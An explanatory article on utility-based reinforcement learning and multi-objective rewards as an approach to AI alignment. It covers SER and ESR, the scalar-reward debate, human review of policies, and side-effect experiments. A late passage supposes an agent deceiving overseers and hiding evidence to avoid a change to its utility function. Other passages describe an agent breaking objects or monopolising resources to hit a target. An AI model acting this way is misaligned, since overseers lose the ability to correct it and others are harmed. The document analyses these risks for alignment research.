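# Utility-based reinforcement learning as an approach to AI alignment

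## What is utility-based reinforcement learning?

Utility-based reinforcement learning is a framework for training artificial agents in which rewards describe what happens and a separate function represents how much the user values the result. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Usually the rewards have to both describe events and express preferences. The framework separates these roles, partly in the hope of making agents easier to steer towards what people want.

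Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) proposed the approach in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a five-page position paper by twelve researchers. It appeared in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS 2024, a conference on autonomous agents, and contains no experiments. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues several goals at once, already used utility functions widely. Vamplew and colleagues added the argument that problems with a single reward would also benefit from them.

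### One reward or several

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function that assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. The return of an episode, a single run from start to finish, is the sum of its discounted rewards. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability.

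Designers sometimes maximise something else, such as the undiscounted total over a fixed number of steps or the average reward per step. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the environment does not determine this choice. The designer therefore makes a judgement about what is valuable before training begins.

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from a single-objective one only in that its reward is a vector, with one number for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operator wants hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. Each policy then has a vector of expected returns, and these vectors can't always be ranked from worst to best. With two objectives, a policy worth (5,5) Pareto-dominates one worth (3,3), which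 means it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. But neither of two policies worth (10,0) and (3,3) dominates the other, because each is better on one objective.

The utility function, u, determines which policy is better by turning each vector into one number. If u adds the two objectives, (10,0) scores 10 and (3,3) scores 6. If u takes the smaller of the two, which is one way to express a wish for balance or fairness, the scores are 0 and 3. Addition is a linear utility function, meaning a weighted sum of the objectives, while taking the minimum is non-linear. Both functions can rank any pair of policies, but they rank these two differently because they represent different user preferences.

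### Averaging before or after

Once chance enters, the user must also decide when to apply u. Scalarised expected return (SER) averages the returns first and then applies the utility function. Expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility function to each episode's return and then averages. Writing **r**₀, **r**₁, **r**₂ for the successive rewards and E for the average over chance, the two formulas are:

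SER: u( E[ **r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + … ] )

ESR: E[ u( **r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + … ) ]

Whether u is applied before or after averaging can change which option the agent prefers. Suppose u takes the minimum of the two rewards, and the agent can choose between a gamble that gives (10,0) or (0,10) with equal chance and a safe option that always gives (3,3). The gamble's average is (5,5), although no single episode gives that result, so under SER the gamble scores 5 and the safe option 3. Under ESR, the gamble scores 0 because both of its outcomes have a minimum of 0, while the safe option still scores 3.

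ESR does not always favour caution. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which utility is the sum of the squares of the two objectives. One lottery pays (4,3) or (2,3) with equal chance; another pays (1,3) nine times in ten and (10,2) otherwise. The steadier first lottery scores higher under SER, 18 to 12.02, but the riskier second one scores higher under ESR, 19.4 to 19, because squaring makes the rare 10 very valuable. With linear utility the two criteria agree, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

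The choice of criterion depends on whether the user cares about the average result over many runs or the result of each run. In their practical guide, Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can make up for a late arrival on Tuesday with an early one on Monday, so SER fits. The other pays a fine for each late day and needs ESR. A patient who will undergo a treatment only once also needs ESR, because their own outcome matters more to them than the average over many patients.

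Some problems fit neither description. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, including Vamplew, 2026) describes a third criterion, which applies u to the reward at every step and then adds up the results. Its example is a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many light bumps are not equivalent to one crash. The paper also argues that a single problem can require all three criteria. For example, toxic substances can harm a worker through one day's dose, a month's total, or the average over years. In a small simulation with three workers and three tasks, each criterion produced a different work schedule, and a method that combined them produced yet another. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, with three runs per method, but the simulation is not needed to show that choosing between SER and ESR can leave out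 something the user cares about.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning as a special case

The 2024 paper unifies single-objective and multi-objective reinforcement learning in two steps. A scalar reward is a vector of length one, so every ordinary Markov decision process is also a multi-objective one. If u is then the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, both formulas above reduce to the expected return. Vamplew and colleagues therefore call their framework a strict generalisation of earlier ones. They expect some critics to argue the reverse, that utility-based learning is merely a special case of learning from scalar rewards, because critics have already said this of multi-objective methods.

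The claim is mathematically sound and not very demanding. The framework also allows utility functions that take in the whole distribution of returns or act on the reward at each step, so it is broader than the SER and ESR formulas. This breadth makes it more a common language than a method, and it does not come with an algorithm that can optimise an arbitrary u. The name "utility-based" is meant to stress that the user's utility becomes explicit, and that when there are several policies to choose from, the user can make the final choice instead of the developer. It is not meant to suggest that ordinary agents lack a measure of utility.

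Proponents of utility-based reinforcement learning justify its added complexity mainly by the difficulty of designing rewards. Imagine an environment with gold nuggets of different sizes at different distances from the start. A designer can easily see that collecting gold should be rewarded, but it is harder to foresee whether the agent will collect small nuggets nearby or walk to a large one far away, because that depends on the relative sizes of the rewards and on the discount factor. Suppose a nugget worth 3 is two steps away, one worth 10 is fifteen steps away, and the agent has time for only one. With γ = 0.9, their discounted values are about 2.4 and 2.1, so the agent chooses the smaller nugget. With γ = 0.95, they are about 2.7 and 4.6, so it chooses the larger one. A designer who only meant to reward collecting gold has therefore also decided, without noticing, how long the agent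 should be willing to wait for a larger reward.

In the utility-based version, the reward records the gold, and the utility function u expresses patience, caution or a preferred amount. Vamplew and colleagues say that this "may make the reward engineer's task easier". The "may" is appropriate because somebody still has to write the utility function, and a badly chosen one will mislead the agent just as a badly chosen reward would. But a person can revise the preferences without changing the reward's record of events.

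### When utility matters with a single reward

With only one reward, the utility function often has no effect. Vamplew and colleagues note that a linear u only rescales the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged, so they expect users of the framework to choose non-linear functions almost exclusively. But a non-linear function can also leave the best policy unchanged.

An increasing utility function u, which always gives a higher return a higher utility, cannot change the choice of policy under SER. If one policy averages 7 and another 5, then u(7) exceeds u(5) whether u is a square root, a logarithm or any other increasing function. In a deterministic environment, u cannot change the choice under ESR either. Each policy that does not randomise has only one possible return, so there is nothing to average, and the expected utility of a policy that does randomise cannot exceed the utility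 of the best return it mixes.

Under ESR, an increasing u can change an agent's choice when outcomes depend on chance. For example, an ordinary agent offered a certain return of 4 or an even gamble on 10 or 0 takes the gamble, because its average return is 5. If u is the square root, the certain return has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.6, so the agent takes the certain return. Hayes and colleagues describe a limit to this effect in their paper on ESR dominance. If one policy is at least as likely as another to exceed every possible level of return, its expected utility is at least as high for every increasing u. An even gamble on 10 or 5 meets this condition against a certain 4, so an agent has no reason to refuse it, however cautious the agent is.

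A utility function that does not always increase changes the agent's choices more. Suppose utility drops by one point for each unit the return is above or below a target of 6, so that 5 and 7 are equally good. Given a choice between certain returns of 7 and 10, an ordinary agent takes 10, but this one takes 7 under either criterion. Vamplew and colleagues have functions of this shape in mind for agents that should stop once they have enough. The order of averaging still matters. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 12 has an average return of 6, so it has the highest possible utility under SER, even though every episode misses the target by 6.

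*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general result with a similar implication. It compares 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective by the policy rankings each can express. One of them applies an arbitrary function to the expected scalar return, which is SER with a single reward. The paper proves that this formalism can express a task that several others cannot, including reward machines, whose rewards can depend on past events. A strictly increasing function leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the extra expressive power must come from functions that are flat or decreasing somewhere.

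### Learning many policies at once

Vamplew and colleagues concede that a developer could also build a target of 6 into the reward itself, but they reply that this would fix a single target before training, whereas a utility function with an adjustable target lets the agent learn policies for many targets. They regard this multi-policy learning as the framework's main new capability for problems with one reward. The developer specifies a family of possible utility functions, the agent learns a set of policies, and the user looks at the resulting behaviours before choosing one. If the user later prefers a different utility function from that family, they can switch policies without further training.

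The agent needs a coverage set, which *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of policies that contains at least one optimal policy for each utility function in the family, under whichever criterion applies. Each policy in the set should be optimal for at least one of those functions, and the set should preferably be as small as possible.

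How large the coverage set must be depends on the family of utility functions. Suppose three policies are available, with certain returns of (10,0), (0,10) and (3,3). If the user's utility is a weighted sum with weights that add to one, the better of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5 and the balanced policy always scores 3, so the two extremes form a coverage set. If the family also includes the minimum of the two returns, the set must also include (3,3), unless the agent may toss a coin between the extremes and the user judges by SER. With a single reward and increasing utility functions under SER, one policy is optimal for every function in the family, so multi-policy learning has no benefit.

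An alternative is to learn every policy that no other policy dominates, without using a utility function, and let the user choose from them. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this set can become prohibitively large. Starting from utility narrows the set, but someone must be able to specify the form of the user's utility function in advance, even if its parameters are left open.

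The simplest way to obtain a coverage set is to train agents one after another, each with a different utility function. Vamplew and colleagues are hopeful about methods that learn the policies in parallel, such as the conditioned network that Abels, Roijers and colleagues describe in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). This neural network estimates the future return on each objective for every available action. Its input includes the state and the user's current weights on the objectives, so the same network yields different policies for different weights. During training, each stored experience updates the estimates twice, once for the current weights, which helps the network adapt quickly, and once for weights drawn at random from those the agent has seen before, which keeps it from forgetting what it learned.

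Abels and colleagues tested the network on a simulated mine cart that collects two ores and burns fuel, while the importance of each ore and of fuel changes. When these importance weights shifted continually, the average shortfall from the best possible result was 0.222 for the conditioned network and 0.398 for a network trained only on the current weights. This suggests that sharing experience between policies worked in this setting. The conditioned network adapts a 2015 design from single-reward research by Tom Schaul and colleagues, in which one network learns to reach many goals. So the 2024 paper's statement that conventional single-objective learning cannot produce multiple policies in this way is too strong, unless "conventional" means training for one fixed goal.

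A more important limitation for the new proposal is that Abels and colleagues used only linear utility functions. With a single reward, a positive weight just rescales the return, so the functions they tested would not change which policy is best. Vamplew and colleagues write that such methods "could readily be adapted" by feeding the network the parameters of a non-linear utility function, and that learning the extra policies would take relatively few additional resources, but they don't test either prediction in their paper.

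## Why do its authors say that one reward number is not enough for alignment?

Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale, two of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, had already argued that a single reward is a poor basis for alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want. *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) examines ethical, legal, military, safety and social frameworks for constraining AI, all of which require an agent to weigh factors that can conflict. For instance, a carer should help patients but also respect a refusal, and a soldier's duty to complete a mission can clash with the duty to spare civilians.

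Vamplew and colleagues criticize the usual decision rule, maximum expected utility, under which an agent gives each outcome one number and picks the action with the highest average. When several factors matter, designers usually produce that number with a weighted sum. The researchers do not object to utility functions themselves, and they show that the frameworks can take that form.

When the reward is a weighted sum, the agent's behaviour depends on the relative scales of the factors. If an injury subtracts 10 points and each unit of output adds 1, the agent will accept an injury for eleven extra units but not for nine. So the designer has to know in advance how much output an agent could gain by injuring someone, and a more capable agent or a longer episode can make that estimate wrong. Some reasonable compromises also never get the highest score under any set of weights, so the agent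 won't choose them however the weights are tuned.

The proposed remedy is multiobjective maximum expected utility, in which the agent keeps the factors separate in a vector and selects actions with a function that need not be a weighted sum. In the 2018 paper, the vector's components are called "utilities" and the function is f. In the 2024 paper, the function is u and "utility" means the value it returns.

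### The care robot

The 2018 paper's example is a care robot that has to balance a patient's compliance with treatment against the patient's autonomy. Suppose, with purely illustrative scores, that the robot has three options. A firm action scores 1.0 for compliance and 0 for autonomy, a permissive action scores (0.5, 1.0), and a compromise scores (0.7, 0.5). If w is the weight on compliance and 1 − w the weight on autonomy, the weighted sums are:

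Firm: w

Permissive: 1 − 0.5w

Compromise: 0.5 + 0.2w

The permissive action scores higher than the compromise whenever w is below about 0.71, and the firm action does so whenever w is above 0.625. These two ranges cover every possible weight, so the compromise never has the highest score. It comes closest at w = 2/3, where it scores 0.63 and the other two actions tie at about 0.67.

A thresholded lexicographic ordering can select the compromise. Under this rule, the agent satisfies the first objective up to a set level, then compares the remaining options on the next objective. With autonomy first and a threshold of 0.5, the firm action fails, while the other two pass and count as equal on autonomy. The agent then chooses the compromise because it scores higher on compliance, at 0.7 compared with 0.5.

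The thresholded ordering is also less sensitive to differences of scale. If a designer records compliance as a percentage and leaves autonomy between 0 and 1, an equally weighted sum switches from the permissive action to the firm one. The thresholded ordering still selects the compromise because it never adds the two objectives together. But its choice depends heavily on the threshold. The robot would choose the permissive action at a threshold of 0.6 and the firm one at 0, so somebody still has to decide how much autonomy is enough.

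The example also requires either that the user judges by ESR or that the robot may not randomise. Mertens and colleagues note that randomised policies can achieve average outcomes between those of deterministic ones. A robot that tosses a coin between the firm and the permissive action averages (0.75, 0.5), which is better than the compromise on compliance and equal on autonomy. If the robot may randomise, a user who judges by SER therefore has no reason to want the compromise. Under ESR the coin toss looks much worse, because half the time the patient has no autonomy at all. ESR seems the right criterion for a patient, so the example holds up.

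### Fairness, reuse and several designers

Fairness is one of three further benefits that Vamplew and colleagues claim for their approach. If each person's welfare is a separate objective, the agent can use maximin, choosing the option in which the worst-off person does best. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum can leave one person with nothing if the others gain enough.

Keeping safety objectives separate also lets designers reuse them. An objective such as avoiding injury can stay the same when a robot moves from cleaning floors to delivering parcels, and only the task objective changes. With a weighted sum, the designer would have to recheck the weight on injuries, because the new task's rewards may be on a different scale. Reuse still requires the safety objective to mean the same thing in both settings, which it might not if a sensor that detects collisions indoors misses them in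 traffic.

The paper also suggests that several designers could write utility functions independently and the agent could discard outliers. Suppose five designers' functions score an action at 6, 7, 7, 8 and 100, and the last score is a mistake. The plain average is 25.6, but dropping the highest and lowest scores brings it down to about 7.3. This assumes that the designers' errors are independent. If three of the five overlook the same danger and their functions all score the action at 100, two of those mistaken scores remain after the extremes are dropped. Designers with similar training who work from the same specification could easily share such an oversight.

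### "Reward is enough" and the reply

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then employed by the AI company DeepMind, defend the opposing view in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can all arise from maximising a reward, which they define as a single number (a scalar). They point to AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to play safely when ahead, without a separate goal for either. In a richer environment, they suggest, even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected could lead an agent to use tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation.

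They also write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. They say that formulations such as multi-objective learning suit specific applications, but they prefer the general problem of maximising cumulative reward because solving it would also solve the special cases.

Vamplew and a larger group of co-authors replied in 2022 that scalar rewards are instead a special case of vector rewards, because a scalar is a vector of length one, and that compressing a vector into a scalar loses information. They also saw a warning in the pebble example, which resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system whose only aim is to make paperclips consumes all available resources. They argued that even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, it would be an unacceptably risky way to produce an intelligence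 that serves people.

Part of this exchange concerns different questions. Silver and colleagues separate their hypothesis, which is about the abilities that emerge from pursuing a reward, from the older claim that rewards can represent every goal. An agent could become highly capable by pursuing a harmful objective, so their hypothesis could be true without solving alignment. Much of the 2022 reply is about biology, including its argument that animals have several drives that work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. This is evidence about how animals are organised, but it doesn't show how engineers should specify goals for machines.

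Silver and Sutton (2025) have since moved closer to their critics on one point, conceding in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that pursuing a single reward signal does not seem, on the surface, to meet the requirements of a general-purpose AI that users can steer reliably. They sketch a solution in which a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users could also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would be used to adjust the network and help correct misalignment.

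Like utility-based reinforcement learning, this design separates measurements of the world from the function that determines their value to the user. But the network's output is still a scalar, and Silver and Sutton add that one can view human feedback as a single overall objective. They therefore accept that user preferences should shape the reward, but not that the agent should learn from a vector. Their combining function is also a learned network, so a user can't simply read off a threshold or a weight.

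### How a scalar can select the compromise

The care-robot example rules out weighted sums but not every scalar reward. A designer could give the robot a reward equal to compliance when autonomy is at least 0.5, and equal to autonomy minus 1 otherwise. The compromise then scores highest, at 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the permissive action and −1 for the firm one. In any one-off choice, an agent that maximises a scalar reward equal to f of the vector selects the same action as an agent that receives the vector and applies f itself.

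The same trick works over many steps if the reward can depend on the past. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a construction in which the agent receives, after each event, the change in utility that the event caused. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode. Maximising the expected total is therefore the same as maximising utility under ESR.

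Suppose the utility u is the smaller of an agent's totals of two goods. The agent collects one unit of the first good, then two units of the second, then another of the first. u starts at 0 and is 0, 1, 1 and 2 after each successive unit, so the scalar rewards, which are the changes in u, are 0, 1, 0 and 1. They correctly add up to the final utility of 2. But the first unit of the second good gave a reward of 1 and the next gave 0, although the two events were identical. To interpret such rewards, the agent needs to know what it has already collected.

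Bowling and colleagues warn that in general this reward requires a complete memory of the past, which may be more than an agent with limited resources can manage. When utility depends only on the returns, the agent can instead keep a running total of the rewards, which is much more compact. An agent that receives vectors also needs the accrued reward in its state when u is non-linear, as Mertens and colleagues point out.

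Both sides of the 2022 exchange can claim that their formulation is more general. A scalar reward is a vector with one component, but any vector problem under ESR can also be written as a scalar problem if the state includes enough of the past. Generality therefore doesn't settle which formulation is safer.

### What scalar rewards cannot express

Scalar rewards face stricter limits when they cannot depend on the past. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, without changing the environment's states, such a reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of policies only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out maximin and maximising one objective subject to a threshold on another, except in degenerate cases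 such as a threshold that every policy meets. The result resembles a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The theorem requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate show that if the designer only wants one policy to come out best, some Markov reward can always achieve this, as long as the policy doesn't randomise and its actions depend only on the current state. They prefer the stricter test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and a reward that ranks the other policies wrongly could then steer the agent to a poor one. That is a good reason, though a designer with a small problem and a reliable algorithm may only need the best policy to rank first.

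In the care robot example, the scalar reward above ranks the compromise first among the three actions and gives the coin toss between the firm and permissive actions an average of −0.25, well below the compromise. But a user who applies the same threshold to average results ranks the coin toss above the compromise. The scalar reproduces the ESR ranking, while Skalse and Abate's theorem about multiple objectives concerns expected returns, as in SER. They also show, in a separate result on attitudes to risk, that a Markov reward can't turn an ordinary return into a non-linear utility for each episode, which ESR with a single reward would require.

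Under SER, even a scalar reward with perfect memory can fail. Bowling and colleagues start from four standard axioms of rational preference. One of them, independence, requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefer it when a coin toss might replace either option with the same third one. Suppose two people receive rewards, and u is the smaller of their average rewards. A certain (3,3) is better than a certain (10,0), because u is 3 rather than 0. If a coin toss might replace either option with (0,10), the averages become (1.5, 6.5) and (5,5). The second option is now better, because u is 5 rather than 1.5. An expected total of scalar rewards always satisfies independence, so no scalar reward can reproduce these preferences.

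A defender of scalar rewards can reply that such preferences are irrational. But many people would think it fairer to toss a coin for an indivisible prize than to give it directly to one of two equally deserving people, and that preference also violates independence. Whether SER's extra freedom is an advantage therefore depends partly on whether the user cares about fair chances as well as fair outcomes.

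Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to obtain a Markov reward. Roughly, an event may change how strongly someone prefers one future to another, but it must not reverse the preference. A preference for balance between two goods violates this axiom, because an agent that receives one unit of either good should then want the other. If preferences satisfy all five axioms and the discount factor can vary between transitions, a Markov reward exists.

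An explicit utility function shares some of these limits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. A utility function u that gives every outcome one number can't either. Strict priorities are also a problem, because a single number can't represent an exact lexicographic ordering over two continuous quantities. A framework that uses u must approximate such an ordering or replace u with a comparison rule. Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which typical Markov rewards can't capture. Adding a utility function over returns does not obviously help, since returns record only what happened, not what the agent could have done.

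Designers can sometimes check whether these limits affect their task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct one if it can, but they assume a finite environment that the designer knows precisely. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms and conclude that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. The most general formalisms can express everything that those ranked below them can, but probably can't be optimised in most cases. Using reward vectors and a non-linear u therefore lets designers express more but makes training harder.

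### The practical case for a vector

The stronger arguments for separate rewards are practical. To build a scalar reward that reproduces a non-linear u, the designer first has to list the objectives, measure each one and write down u, so the scalar is a compressed version of a multi-objective specification. People may also find it easier to state that autonomy must reach 0.5 than to invent a single reward with the same effect. The expressivity theorems can't show how often people would get either version right. Finding out would take experiments with designers.

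Separate rewards can also make an agent's decisions more transparent. A total reward of 7 might mean seven points for output and no harm, or ten points for output minus three for harm. In their 2022 reply, Vamplew and co-authors argued that an agent with a single objective can explain an action only by reporting that it expected the highest reward, while a multi-objective agent can show which trade-off it made and what it expected from the alternatives. An agent that learns from the total makes no separate prediction of the harm its next action will cause. A developer could log output and harm separately during training, but the log would cover only past events.

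Preferences can also change after training. One example in the 2022 reply is a self-driving car whose single reward combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel consumption. If fuel becomes much more expensive, its developers have to redesign the reward and the car has to learn a new policy. With multi-policy learning, the car could switch to a more economical policy at once. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward network would also respond to the new preference, but their agent would still have to learn to act on the revised reward, unless its training had covered similar ones.

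## Would an explicit utility function give people more control and safer agents?

In the 2018 paper, the system's designer chooses the function that balances the factors, while in the 2024 paper, Vamplew and colleagues leave the final choice among the learned policies to the end user. They think engineers should not decide what users should value. They also expect people to find it easier to judge behaviour they can see than to set the right numbers in advance.

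### A mining company's decision

Their most detailed example is a mining company that must deliver a fixed amount of a resource under contract. It can work as usual or gamble on exploration, which might yield far more or leave it short. If it breaks the contract, it pays a penalty and its reputation suffers. A strict constraint to meet the contract would rule out the gamble however large the possible gain, while a reward of sales minus penalties would ignore the damage to its reputation. Treating reputation as a separate objective would require a way to measure it.

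In the utility-based version, the reward only counts the units mined, and the utility function does the rest:

u = price × units mined − breach × (penalty + h)

Here "breach" is 1 if the company breaks the contract and 0 otherwise, and h is the estimated cost of the damage to its reputation. The agent learns a policy for each of many values of h.

Suppose the contract is for 60 units, the price is 1 and the penalty is 20. Normal work yields 70 units for certain, so its utility is 70. Exploration yields 200 or 40 units with equal chance, so its utility is 200 if it succeeds and 20 − h if it fails, which averages 110 − h/2. Exploration is therefore better than normal work only when h is below 80. The managers need to judge only whether h is more or less than 80, not estimate it precisely.

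This only works if the agent applies u to each episode, as in ESR. Exploration yields 120 units on average, so under SER, which applies u to that average, the company never appears to break its contract. Exploration then has a utility of 120 whatever the value of h, so the agent would recommend it to every manager. A user who chooses from a menu of policies therefore still depends on the developer choosing the right criterion. The company's customers, who bear part of the risk, don't get to choose.

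Users could also choose how cautious the agent should be. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, and a parameter α sets what share of outcomes to include. If h is 0, exploration gives a reward of 200 or 20 with equal probability. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average of 110, so the agent explores. With α = 0.5, only the worse half counts and exploration scores 20, so the agent does normal work instead. Researchers normally fix α before training, but Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning policies for many values of α and letting a person choose among them.

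### Reviewing the choice

People can still choose badly or change their minds. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues, proposes a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent learns a set of policies and carries out the one that best fits the current utility function. An overseer then reviews the result, after an incident or at regular intervals.

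The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the mining company underestimated h, it can switch to another policy at once. If the agent misjudged the chances of finding ore, it needs more training. If nobody thought to include groundwater pollution, the developers have to add an objective and change the system. Quick switching therefore helps least with missing objectives, which are a central worry in alignment. The agent had no reason to avoid the harm, and the review may come too late to undo it.

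The agent can also ask for help before it acts. In the paper's example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, product damage and production. The system should refer the decision to a responsible person or, if it can't reach one, try to shut down safely. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system may have to act immediately and report its action afterward for review.

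To do this, the agent needs to estimate its own uncertainty about what people want. One simple method would be to keep a range of plausible utility functions and ask for help when they lead to different choices. If the mining company puts h between 50 and 70, exploration is better throughout the range and the agent can proceed. If the range is 60 to 100, the agent should ask. An agent with a scalar reward could also be uncertain about that reward and ask for help, but separate objectives make it easier to identify which trade-off is uncertain.

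Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might be motivated to deceive its overseers and very good at it, or that its reasoning might be too complex for people to follow. They argue that oversight is still worth attempting, and that a multi-objective agent would be more transparent than a single-objective one, but they don't claim this would guarantee control. Their cycle also allows the AI itself or another AI to be the overseer. An explicit utility function does not remove the motive for deception. Switching to a different function will usually lead to worse results by the standard of the current one, so an agent that could foresee the switch might have a reason to hide the evidence that would prompt it.

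### Agents that stop at enough

An agent that always seeks more reward can do damage when the reward leaves something out. For example, an agent that gathers a shared resource might take so much that other agents go without. With several objectives, designers can make the agent switch to another objective once it has enough of the first. With a single reward, the agent has no other objective to switch to, and it still gains by getting more reward even if each extra unit adds less utility than the last.

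Vamplew and colleagues therefore suggest a utility function that falls once the agent exceeds a target ω:

u = −|ω − return|

With a target of ω = 10, a policy that returns 0 or 20 with equal chance gets a perfect score of 0 under SER but −10 under ESR, while a policy that always returns 9 scores −1 under both. An SER agent would therefore prefer the first policy, and half the time it would take twice what the user wanted. That makes SER a poor choice if the target is meant to limit what the agent takes.

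Penalising an excess can also create an incentive to do harm. Suppose the reward subtracts a point for each object the agent breaks. An agent with a return of 12 could then raise its utility from −2 to 0 by breaking two objects. Designers can avoid this by recording damage as a separate objective, but the problem then no longer has a single reward.

A more general objection is that an agent with a target return has no incentive to accumulate without limit, but it still maximises expected utility and can go to extremes to make sure of hitting the target. Suppose the target is 10, and one plan reaches it with 99% probability and otherwise returns 0, while another reaches it with 99.9% probability. Their expected utilities are −0.1 and −0.01, so the agent prefers the second plan, even if that plan is more reliable only because it locks everyone else out of the resource. Treating all returns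 between 8 and 12 as equally good would not solve this, because the agent would still prefer the plan most likely to land in that range.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) instead gives the agent a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration. One example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At every step, the algorithm works out what the agent must aim for next so that the expected totals stay within the set. Many policies usually qualify, so the agent can choose more cautious actions. The algorithm guarantees that the agent meets a feasible aspiration, provided the environment is finite, never returns to an earlier state and is fully known to the agent.

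A utility function could express the same goal under SER by giving 1 to every acceptable average and 0 to the rest. Many policies would then tie, and Dima and colleagues add a way to choose among them. But their aspirations apply to expected totals, so they share SER's weakness. A shopper who is equally likely to come home with no fruit or twenty pieces meets the target of ten on average. The aspiration alone does not exclude this policy, though a separate safety rule against variable results could.

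### Experiments on side effects

Another way to restrain an agent is to make its side effects a separate objective. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, using one reward for the task and another for the agent's impact on its surroundings. The impact reward is calculated directly from the state of the environment, so people don't have to specify it for each task. At each step, the agent is scored on the change in its impact. For instance, it loses a point when it opens a door and regains the point when it closes the door, so the total impact reward for an episode depends only on how the final state differs from the starting one.

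The test environments are small grid worlds:

- In two bottle tasks, the agent carries bottles along a corridor of five squares and may drop one if it carries two at once. Dropped bottles break in one version, and the agent can pick them up again in the other.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take longer and push it somewhere from which it can be moved back.
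- In Doors, the agent can take a long way round or a short cut through doors that it should close behind it.

The researchers scored the agents on a hidden measure that also penalised lasting side effects, such as broken bottles or open doors. The safety-first agents used a thresholded lexicographic ordering, which counts the task reward only once the impact is acceptable.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert later compared this approach with soft maximin, a more flexible trade-off. Their utility function turns a positive value x on an objective into ln(x + 1) and a negative one into 1 − e⁻ˣ, and adds the results. A gain of 3 therefore contributes about 1.4 and a loss of 3 about −19. As with maximin, a bad result on one objective weighs heavily, but gains elsewhere still count. The table gives average hidden scores during 5,000 training episodes and then after training, with 100 repetitions for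 each agent.

| Task | Equally weighted sum | Safety threshold first | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5, then 27.4 | 1.8, then 36.0 | 6.5, then 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8, then 43.7 | 27.1, then 43.6 | 28.0, then 43.6 |
| Sokoban | −15.0, then −4.0 | 10.8, then 40.0 | −10.3, then 4.4 |
| Doors | −0.5, then 25.0 | 3.9, then 43.0 | 4.4, then 43.0 |

Soft maximin did better than the threshold during training on three of the four tasks, but the two were level on those three by the end. The thresholded agent probably lagged because it gives the task little weight until it can keep its impact acceptable. Early in training, its own random actions make every way of finishing the task look too risky, so it sometimes stalls. On the fourth task, Sokoban, the threshold's strict priority on safety worked much better.

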